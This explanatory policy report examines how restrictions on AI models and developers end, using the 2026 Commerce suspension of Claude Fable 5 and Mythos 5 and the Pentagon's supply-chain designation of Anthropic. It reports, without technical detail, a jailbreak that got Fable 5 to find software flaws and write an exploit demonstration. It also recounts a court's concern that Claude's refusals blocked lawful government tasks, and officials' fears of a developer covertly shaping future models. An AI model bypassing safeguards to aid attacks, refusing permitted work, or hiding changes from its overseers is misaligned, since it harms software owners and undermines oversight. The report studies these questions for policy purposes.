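# Conditions for Lifting Restrictions on AI Models and Developers

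## What can be restricted, and how does a restriction end?

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce issued an order against two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic, the company that makes them, switched both off for every customer. On 18 June four members of Congress asked Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, what specific criteria would lead the department to rescind the order, how long the decision would take, and who in the administration would make it (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

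A restriction is an official order or rule that stops or limits the use of an AI model, its developer's business, or one thing the model can do. Its exit condition is whatever must be true before the authority lifts it. Some exit conditions are explicit, meaning the authority states them in advance and precisely enough for an outsider to check whether they have been met. Others are vague, either because nobody has written them down or because the wording lets the authority decide what satisfies them. The members of Congress wanted an explicit condition, but the export rule that Commerce seems to have used does not require one.

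### Models, developers and capabilities

A model suspension, such as the June order, restricts one named model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. A developer bar applies to a company and covers its products in general. In early 2026, for example, the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a company's products out of defence contracts. A capability restriction applies to one thing that models can do. For example, the EU's amending law of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material.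 The new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

The type of restriction largely determines how the developer can respond. If a model is suspended, its developer can fix it or sell a different one. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available in June. Neither option helps under a developer bar, because the company itself has to change, perhaps in its ownership, security, or relations with the government. Under a capability restriction, the developer can block that capability and keep selling the model without it.

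Model suspensions have two difficulties of their own. First, if rival models have the same dangerous capability, suspending one removes little of the hazard, and the authority will struggle to write a criterion for lifting the suspension that the unrestricted rivals would pass. Second, a model's name doesn't reliably identify the software being restricted. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, with certain safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. A developer that rebuilds a suspended model's safeguards has arguably made a new product, and whether the suspension still covers it depends on how carefully the order is drafted.

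### What the restriction is for

Authorities restrict things for different reasons, and the reason ought to determine the ending.

A restriction meant to remove a hazard should last as long as the hazard does. Suppose users have found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and can now make the model find exploitable flaws in other people's software. The restriction should end once engineers have fixed the fault and the fix has passed some test, regardless of how well the developer behaved or how long the model has been off the market. This can justify a very short suspension if engineers fix the fault in two days, or an indefinite one if nobody knows how to fix it.

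A change in a company's conduct takes longer to verify than a change in a model. A regulator that bars a developer for concealing incidents is worried that it will conceal the next one, and a good test result on the current model is almost no evidence that it won't. The regulator will want new procedures, someone to inspect them, and a period in which the company had the opportunity to repeat the violation and did not.

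A restriction imposed as a punishment ends after a set time. In US procurement law, for example, certain statutes exclude government contractors for particular kinds of misconduct. The Congressional Research Service (2012), which advises Congress, wrote that these exclusions "are punishments", that the statute prescribes how long they last, and that agency heads generally cannot waive them. The exclusion lasts the full term even if the contractor reforms on the first day, and it ends on schedule even if the contractor has fixed nothing. A fixed term would therefore be a poor way to handle a hazard, though it does tell the company when the restriction will end.

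An authority may also restrict a model or a developer as leverage to get something, such as a contract term or access to the company's systems. The restriction then ends when the two sides strike a deal. Such an authority has a reason to leave the condition for lifting the restriction vague, because once it states what it wants, it can hardly ask for more. The developer has little reason to spend money on repairs unless it thinks the authority wants them.

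Real orders mix these purposes, and an authority can cite one while pursuing another. A rough test is whether the authority would lift the restriction if the target fixed the stated fault and did nothing else. If it would not, either the authority doubts the fix or the stated fault was not its only reason. Outsiders often cannot tell which, unless the authority committed in advance to what would count as a fix.

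### The parts of an exit condition

A complete exit condition specifies the criterion the restriction's target must meet, the evidence that will show it has done so, who will decide and by when, how the restriction will be lifted, and what would justify reimposing it.

In the jailbreak example, with invented numbers, the criterion might be that the known jailbreak and close variants succeed in fewer than one attempt in a thousand. The evidence might be a test by an outside laboratory on the exact version the developer means to release. A named official might then have ten working days to decide. The condition should also include a default outcome if the official does not decide in time, because otherwise missing the deadline would have no consequence. The manner of return is whether access comes back all at once or in steps by user group, capability or scale, which is called a staged return.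 Grounds for reimposition are the findings that would let the authority put the restriction back, such as a new jailbreak of the same severity. Reimposing a restriction under a procedure settled in advance is usually called snapback.

Any of these can be missing even when the others are in place. A precise criterion is of little use to a developer if no official has to review the evidence, and a firm deadline doesn't help much if the official can refuse for any reason. The members of Congress asked Lutnick about the criteria, the timeline, the decision-maker and the evaluations behind the order. They did not ask what evidence would be enough to end the order or what could cause it to be reimposed.

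### The "is informed" letter

The members understood the June order to be an "is informed" letter, an instrument from US export control. Exporters normally find out whether they need a licence by looking up their product on a published list. An "is informed" letter instead imposes a licence requirement by notifying a company directly. The members cited section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, under which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may inform a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence for specific exports, re-exports or transfers. BIS may do so if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will serve a "military-intelligence end use" in China, Russia or one of several other listed countries, or reach a military-intelligence body belonging to one of them.

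A company that receives such a letter can apply for a licence, or BIS can withdraw the requirement. BIS reviews licence applications "with a presumption of denial". For withdrawal, section 744.22 sets no criterion or deadline, does not require BIS to reconsider the requirement, and names nobody whom the company could ask.

The legal basis is also a poor fit for a fault that engineers can repair. Section 744.22 concerns who might end up using an item and for what. Anthropic said that the government was worried in June about a possible jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards, and that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. A US official confirmed that the directive existed. If Anthropic's account is right, closing the jailbreak might reduce the risk of diversion to a foreign intelligence service, but a developer cannot tell from the rule whether the reduction would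 be enough.

### Exclusion from US government contracts

Procurement exclusions end in more varied ways. The Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors* describes two common types, debarment and suspension. A debarred contractor generally cannot win new federal contracts for a fixed period, while a suspended contractor is excluded for as long as an investigation or litigation about its conduct continues, with no end date set in advance.

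Orders under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 are a newer instrument and matter more for AI developers. They can exclude a supplier from federal procurement, or remove its products from federal systems, because of the risk the supplier or its products pose to the government's supply chain. Under the U.S. Code, the official who issues an order must notify the supplier and, so far as national security and law enforcement allow, share the information behind it. Officials must review every order at least once a year. The only sentence on how an order ends provides that orders "may be rescinded" by an authorised official of the issuing agency. The implementing regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, adds that officials may not broaden an order when they modify it.

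The supplier therefore knows who decides and that an official will review the order within twelve months. It does not know what the official will look for, and the official may complete the review each year and change nothing. The courts offer limited help. A supplier has 60 days from notification to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, where it may argue that the *issuance* of the order was unlawful. The statute bars most other judicial review. A company that lost that argument, or never made it, and then removed the risk in the eighth month would have no obvious place to take its evidence except back to the agency.

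### EU product law and the AI Act

European product-safety law used to contain a much better rule for ending restrictions. Article 21(4) of *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) required any ban, withdrawal or recall to be "promptly withdrawn or amended" once the company demonstrated that it had taken effective action. The company carried the burden of proof, and "effective" was open to argument, but the authority had a duty that the company could cite.

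EU law no longer contains that duty. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which has applied since July 2021, deleted the whole chapter. A table at the end of the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2024) matches the first three paragraphs of the old Article 21 with provisions in the new Article 18, but shows no successor for the fourth.

Under the procedural protections in Article 18, every measure "shall state the exact grounds on which it is based", and the authority must tell the company what remedies it has. The authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to be heard before acting. If urgency rules that out, it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards, and the measure "shall be reviewed promptly". Article 18 requires this review only when the authority acted before hearing the company, so a company that had its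 hearing, lost, and repaired its product a month later is not entitled to one under that article.

The company could still build a case from other articles. Article 16(5) directs authorities to ban or restrict a product where the company has failed to take corrective action or where the non-compliance or risk "persists", and Article 14 requires them to act proportionately, so an authority would have trouble defending a ban on a product that everyone agreed was now safe. Article 20 requires authorities to tell the Commission when they modify or withdraw a measure against a serious risk, which presupposes that they do withdraw such measures. A national court might well accept these arguments, but they rely on implication because the explicit rule is gone. Great Britain inherited the 2008 text and has kept the rule. Under its *Market Surveillance Framework and Controls of Products*, a measure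 still "must be promptly withdrawn or amended" once the company shows effective action. The EU may yet restore the rule. A European Parliament document (2026) gives the third quarter of 2026 as the expected date for a proposal to replace the market surveillance framework.

One restriction in the 2019 regulation does end by itself. When border officials hold a product on suspicion, Article 27 requires them to release it after four working days if the other import formalities are in order and the market surveillance authority has not asked them to keep holding it. By contrast, a ban already in place inside the market continues if the authority does nothing.

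The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adopts this procedure without closing the gap. Under the Future of Life Institute's text of *Article 79*, a national authority that finds a risky AI system in breach of the Act must order corrective action within 15 working days at most. If the company does not do enough in that time, the authority must take provisional measures to ban, restrict, withdraw or recall the system. The measure counts as justified if neither another member state nor the Commission objects within three months, or within 30 days for practices that the Act prohibits outright. The authority must report the "nature and duration" of its measure to the Commission and the other states, and Article 18 of the 2019 regulation applies. A company can avert a ban by repairing the system before the deadline, but Article 79 has no clause on lifting a measure once it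 is in place, so a later repair has no stated effect.

The Commission directly supervises general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build their products. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), its enforcement powers over their providers began on 2 August 2026 and include ordering corrective measures and fining a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. Article 5(3) lets the Commission keep a model off the market as an interim measure, even before opening proceedings, if the matter is urgent and there is a prima facie case that the provider has broken the Act. The article sets no time limit for such a ban and gives no ground for ending it.

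The same regulation is more specific about reopening cases. Under Article 6(2), the Commission may reopen a closed case if, for example, the measures it requested prove ineffective, the provider breaks commitments that the Commission had made binding, the decision to close rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or the model's systemic risks change significantly. These grounds apply to proceedings that can lead to a fine, so they are not strictly grounds for reimposing a ban. Neither section 744.22 nor the US rules on rescinding exclusion orders come as close to a written reimposition clause.

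## What happened when the US government restricted Anthropic twice in 2026?

The Commerce Department's order suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. The Pentagon's developer bar on Anthropic began three months earlier and was still in force in November. The government published no exit condition when it imposed either restriction. The suspension ended after Anthropic repaired the reported fault and made some promises about future models. The developer bar grew out of a disagreement over what the military may do with Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and it is much harder to say what would end it.

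### The June model suspension

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the public got Fable 5, which had the stronger safeguards, while Mythos 5 went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of Amazon's report and issued its order on 12 June.

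Anthropic considers the bypass minor. It had set Fable 5's safety classifiers, the smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests, to also block many requests that were probably harmless, so an attacker would have to get through a wide margin before reaching anything dangerous. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's researchers got only as far as these probably harmless requests. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

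This is a good argument against singling out Fable 5. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it covers only what Amazon's researchers happened to ask for. An official reading their report on 12 June could reasonably have worried that more work on the same technique would produce something the other models could not do. More than 80 cybersecurity executives disagreed with the government and signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane.

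The order required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could access either model. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"), so the requirement covered a French customer in Chicago and Anthropic's own foreign employees in San Francisco. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane, and no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. A developer that already verified nationality might have kept serving Americans.

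The two sides describe the days before the order differently. The administration says Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic did not respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic mentions no such request in its published timeline. If officials did ask and Anthropic refused, they had some reason to want promises about its conduct as well as a repaired model.

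In their letter of 18 June, members of Congress also asked whether Commerce had first invited Anthropic to pause or repair the model, and whether unrestricted models, including ones anyone can download, had the same capability. They asked for answers by 26 June to these questions and the ones about criteria, timing and the decision-maker.

### Partial and full clearance

That day Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that partly lifted the suspension. More than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, could now access Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these trusted partners and cited "significant progress" in the two sides' daily talks. Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access, but Fable 5 stayed offline.

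The model with fewer safeguards came back first, even though the reported problem was a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. The order's legal basis may explain this, because it concerns who might end up using an item. According to Axios, Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would reach people who should not have them. Semafor had also reported a separate US concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China. The partner in question was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Unlike a better classifier, a list of approved users directly addresses the risk of the models reaching the wrong people.

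On 30 June Lutnick lifted the rest of the suspension, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarises Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw. Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the restrictions after Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

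By then Anthropic had also trained a new safety classifier. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

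The 99 percent figure applies to only one known technique. Anthropic did not say how many attempts it was based on or report a result for close variants, so outsiders cannot tell how much harder it would be to find the next bypass.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, also examined the safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", which is the company's wording and not CAISI's. If this account is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that were in place when the government suspended the model, so their verdict can't be what separated the suspended Fable 5 from the cleared one.

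### Which of these was a condition?

The three commitments are the most likely conditions for lifting the suspension, since Lutnick named them when he lifted it and wrote that failure to keep them could bring it back. The new classifier was probably necessary too, because Commerce is unlikely to have cleared Fable 5 with the reported vulnerability unfixed. But the passages of Lutnick's letters that journalists have quoted don't set a blocking rate or a test that the model had to pass. CAISI's testing may have given him evidence or only reassured him.

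On 12 June a careful reader of the news could have guessed that Anthropic would have to close the bypass. Nobody could have predicted how completely, or that Anthropic would promise to cooperate on protocols for future models, which has little to do with a fault in a model already on sale. Anthropic may have learned what Commerce wanted during the daily talks, but its customers and competitors had no such source. Spencer Fane noted in July that the specific terms of the commitments were still undisclosed. Judging by the letters, Lutnick made the decision himself, which settles one of the questions from Congress.

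The commitments suggest that Commerce would not have lifted the suspension if Anthropic had only fixed the bypass. One of two possible explanations is that patching a single jailbreak achieves little. Anthropic wrote that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a sensible official would want to know how the company will handle the next one and to hear about it quickly.

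The other explanation is that the suspension gave the government leverage to get something it had no legal power to demand. Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which disclaims any mandatory licensing of AI models. Commerce then obtained a promise about future releases from a company whose best products it had taken off the market. However, Anthropic says that it had been working with the government for ten weeks and that its commitments partly reflect earlier collaboration. It published four commitments, more detailed than Lutnick's three, which include early government access to major new models and their safeguards, and computing power for government testing. Some of this would probably have happened anyway. Outsiders can't tell how much of it resulted from the suspension, but they could have if the government had set an explicit condition for lifting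 it.

Officials defended the order on grounds of security and speed. The administration feared that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries could misuse the models, and on the day the suspension ended the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons, as Sobhan reported. Benno Kass, a Commerce spokesman, told Semafor that the department had worked diligently "in just two weeks" to keep America ahead in AI while protecting its security. He has a point about the pace, since few formal procedures for lifting a restriction would have finished by 30 June.

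Critics objected mostly to the lack of any procedure. Spencer Fane pointed out that the government imposed and lifted the controls through private letters, without notice to the businesses that depended on the models, and that Lutnick's final letter guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal if he acts again. European lawmakers complained of an American "kill switch". The speed that Kass praised is also a weak precedent, because it depended on a company with a great deal to lose, a fault that its engineers could fix in days, and a Secretary who wanted to settle. Another developer that received the same order would still not know what it had to do to have it lifted.

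### How the Pentagon came to bar Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the longer history of the developer bar, most of which the parties do not dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and officials did not treat this as a security problem. They gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

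In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that no supplier would hold a veto over his department.

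The Pentagon denied wanting the prohibited uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. So the dispute was less about what the military planned to do than about who would decide what it could do.

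On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if the company did not accept the term by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The ultimatum set an explicit condition for avoiding a restriction, with a named decision-maker and a deadline. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

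Once the government acted, it dropped the condition. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation, forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, and wrote, "This decision is final." The formal letter, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, made the exclusion permanent and gave the company 30 days to appeal. But that same morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

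### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them separately. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code allows the Secretary to exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) notes that the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly and allows challenges only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. On 9 March the company sued in San Francisco and Washington.

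The first rulings conflicted. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation, Trump's directive to the agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier by lawful means. The government appealed, but both sides then asked the appeals court to wait for the ruling from Washington.

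On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Anthropic under the 2018 Act while a judge forbade it to do so under the other law.

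Even the extent of the bar was uncertain. Hegseth had told contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, but a law firm's summary, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, reports that government lawyers told Lin's court contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Lin later noted that nobody had rescinded Hegseth's order. Meanwhile, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it.

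### The August judgment

On 27 August Lin set aside the section 3252 designation. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a hearing before acting.

Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation simply by accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February. In March Michael had warned that the company might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. The government stopped pressing that claim after Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin wrote that the remaining issue was "trust". The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral and policy judgments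 into a future version, regardless of the contract.

She also held that section 3252 concerns covert acts, and that a company that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. She found no sign that Hegseth had considered less drastic measures, although the statute required him to.

The government's supporters thought the judge had missed the practical problem. Writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that the judgment gives too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. A commander does need to know beforehand whether a tool will work, but this is a reason to buy a different tool, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do that.

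### The September ruling

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report on a small news site, quotes the opinion at length. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, began from the wording of the 2018 Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority read this as requiring no bad motive. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks.

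According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority noted that Claude's restrictions had already stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Anthropic answered that it has no remote switch. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

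The majority deferred to Hegseth on the remaining points. It said he could make "a clean break" without examining every possible use of Claude. It considered any failure to give Anthropic advance notice harmless, because the Pentagon sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, reasoning that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions about regulating AI.

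Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the Act as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, because it appears beside verbs such as "sabotage". In her view, Congress did not intend it to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She also described what the ruling would mean for whichever company replaces Anthropic: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

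Henderson's argument about consequences seems stronger. Every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading every developer can "manipulate" its product. The excluded developer differs in that the Secretary objects to its particular refusals. It is less clear whether the statute's wording allows this. The two courts interpreted different definitions, so they did not contradict each other on this question, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. But they disagreed about the facts. Lin found that the government had retaliated against speech, while the majority found that it had responded to a refusal.

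Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was pending in late November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) argues that the court will probably agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Observers expected the government to appeal Lin's judgment, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

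### What would end the Pentagon's bar?

In June, Anthropic could offer the government a technical fix. Engineers trained a classifier, and the company could cite the results of CAISI's examination. Anthropic did not have to give up any principle, and it still insisted that the original bypass was minor. No comparable fix is available for the Pentagon's bar, because Anthropic regards the two prohibitions as deliberate policy and the Pentagon regards them as the problem.

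The obvious way for Anthropic to end its exclusion is to accept "all lawful uses". This should work if the D.C. Circuit majority is right that the company was excluded because it refused those terms. It might not work on the account the government gave in Lin's court. If officials fear that Anthropic will secretly shape future versions of Claude, signing a contract would not remove that fear, and the company would have abandoned its policy while remaining excluded. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That is true of every large AI model, so no supplier can remove this risk.

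The Pentagon could turn some of its concerns into an explicit condition by listing the lawful tasks that a new Claude model must complete and excluding only versions that fail. According to the evidence before the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers already test each new model before deployment, and Anthropic cannot change it afterwards. Such a condition would address the fear of unexpected refusals and most of the fear of hidden changes. Testing cannot settle the dispute over the two prohibited uses, where either the Pentagon would have to accept the exceptions or Anthropic would have to drop them. But Michael's email of 4 March suggests that the two sides were once close to wording they could both sign.

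Hegseth or a successor could also decide to lift the exclusion. The yearly review under the 2018 Act should bring it before an official again by March 2027. Hegseth refused to reconsider nine days before Commerce suspended the two models, and the Pentagon has so far kept Anthropic excluded even though Commerce found in late June that the company had appropriate safeguards.

The full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court could end the bar without any agreement by setting the designation aside. Military contractors could then use Claude again without breaching the exclusion, but Anthropic would not necessarily regain the Pentagon as a customer. Even Lin's judgment, the more favourable of the two to Anthropic, leaves the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by ordinary lawful means and buy from a company that accepts its terms.

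## When does a promise to lift a restriction change behaviour?

After February 2026, Anthropic could not tell whether accepting the Pentagon's terms would end its exclusion. A company in that position has little reason to comply, however much the exclusion harms it. It lacks an assurance, a promise that the authority will lift the restriction if the company complies and keep it otherwise.

### Threats and assurances

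*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 remark that "the object of a threat is to give somebody a choice". A gunman who says "one more step and I shoot" implies that he won't shoot if you stop. If he means to shoot anyway, you gain nothing by stopping.

Schelling thought assurances were harder to give when the demand is for action. If a gunman orders you to move back a mile, you will wonder whether he will demand a second mile next, and Schelling doubted that much besides a long record of kept promises could reassure you. Restrictions add another difficulty. A state that threatens an attack can keep its promise not to attack by doing nothing. But sanctions, as the political scientist Reid Pauly points out in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, are already in force during negotiations, so the state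 that imposed them has to act to keep its word. Similarly, an official can break a promise to lift a model suspension by doing nothing.

Cebul and colleagues tested the theory in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Each person read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatens to challenge US forces in the area if the United States refuses, but the Chinese leader also says he looks forward to peaceful relations. The researchers randomly varied which country had military superiority in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had gone back to press for more.

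Respondents who read that China had kept the deal rated its assurance about a third of a point more credible on a five-point scale. They found the threat no less credible and were about 13 percent less willing to resist the demand. Chinese military superiority raised the credibility of the threat by 0.4 points but lowered that of the assurance by nearly 0.2. Overall, superiority still made people more willing to concede, though the researchers warn that this could reverse where the threat is already credible.

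The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and a company's directors might reason differently about a costly repair. But the Chinese leader offered the same reassurance in every version, so it was the record with Vietnam that changed their minds. Authorities have barely begun to restrict AI models and have almost no record of lifting restrictions, so developers will probably draw strong conclusions from the first few cases.

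Pauly calls the tension between the two kinds of credibility the assurance dilemma. In *When Do Threats Work?*, he argues that the steps a government takes to make its threats believable also make its assurances less believable. He says this helps explain why US threats have succeeded only 18 to 31 percent of the time, depending on the estimate. For example, when Hegseth announced that his decision on Anthropic was final, he showed resolve but also signalled to the company that concessions would be pointless.

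According to Pauly, targets have several good reasons to expect punishment whatever they do. The coercer may have tied several demands to one punishment, so meeting one brings no relief. It may share control with others who will punish the target anyway. Or the concession may reveal something that makes the coercer want more. A developer could face all three problems. It might fix a jailbreak but stay suspended over a dispute about its foreign customers, or satisfy one department while another keeps it excluded. If it shares its test logs to prove that a repair works, officials may find faults in them that nobody had asked about.

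The 2017 WannaCry attack shows how little a severe threat can achieve without an assurance that complying will end the harm. Hackers encrypted the files on about 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 to restore them. Victims had no reason to think that paying would recover their files, and only about 300 had paid a week later, according to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*. Some of the others presumably had backups, so distrust can't explain every refusal.

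### A simple model

Suppose a developer can fix a fault at a cost of *c*, and that returning its model to the market is worth *V*. Let *p* be the chance that the authority lifts the restriction if the developer fixes the fault, and *q* the chance that the restriction ends even if it doesn't. The developer can expect *pV* − *c* if it fixes the fault and *qV* if it does not. If it cares only about money, it will fix the fault when

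(*p* − *q*)*V* > *c*.

Suppose a model would earn its developer $100 million if a restriction were lifted, and the repair needed to comply costs $20 million. If the chance of the restriction being lifted is 0.9 with the repair (*p*) and 0.1 without it (*q*), the repair raises expected revenue by $80 million, so the developer makes it. If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.35, the gain is only $15 million, so the developer leaves the fault alone. The authority in the second example isn't especially harsh to developers that comply, but it lifts the restriction so often for those that don't that the repair isn't worth its cost.

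A generous authority can get the same bad result if the developer expects a court or a new minister to lift the restriction anyway. If *p* is 0.9 but the developer puts *q* at 0.75, the gain is again $15 million. Both numbers are the developer's beliefs, so an authority's firm intention to keep its promise helps only if the developer knows about it. Uncertainty about what the standard requires also lowers *p*, because a developer may fix the fault and still fall short.

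The June suspension is weak evidence that vague conditions work. Anthropic trained a new classifier in less than three weeks to regain the right to sell its best models. If the repair cost one-fiftieth of what those sales were worth, any gap between *p* and *q* of more than two percentage points would have justified it, so almost any promise would have been enough. A developer with an expensive repair and a less valuable product would need a much stronger promise.

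Delay reduces *V*, because a model loses commercial value as better ones appear. Suppose that value halves every four months, which is not an outlandish assumption. An eight-month wait then cuts $100 million to $25 million. With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.1, repairing the model raises the developer's expected return by $20 million. The repair also costs $20 million, so the first developer now only breaks even, although the authority's promise is as reliable as before. Halving the cost of the repair to $10 million would extend the break-even wait by only four months, to a year.

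### Does a better chance of exit improve compliance?

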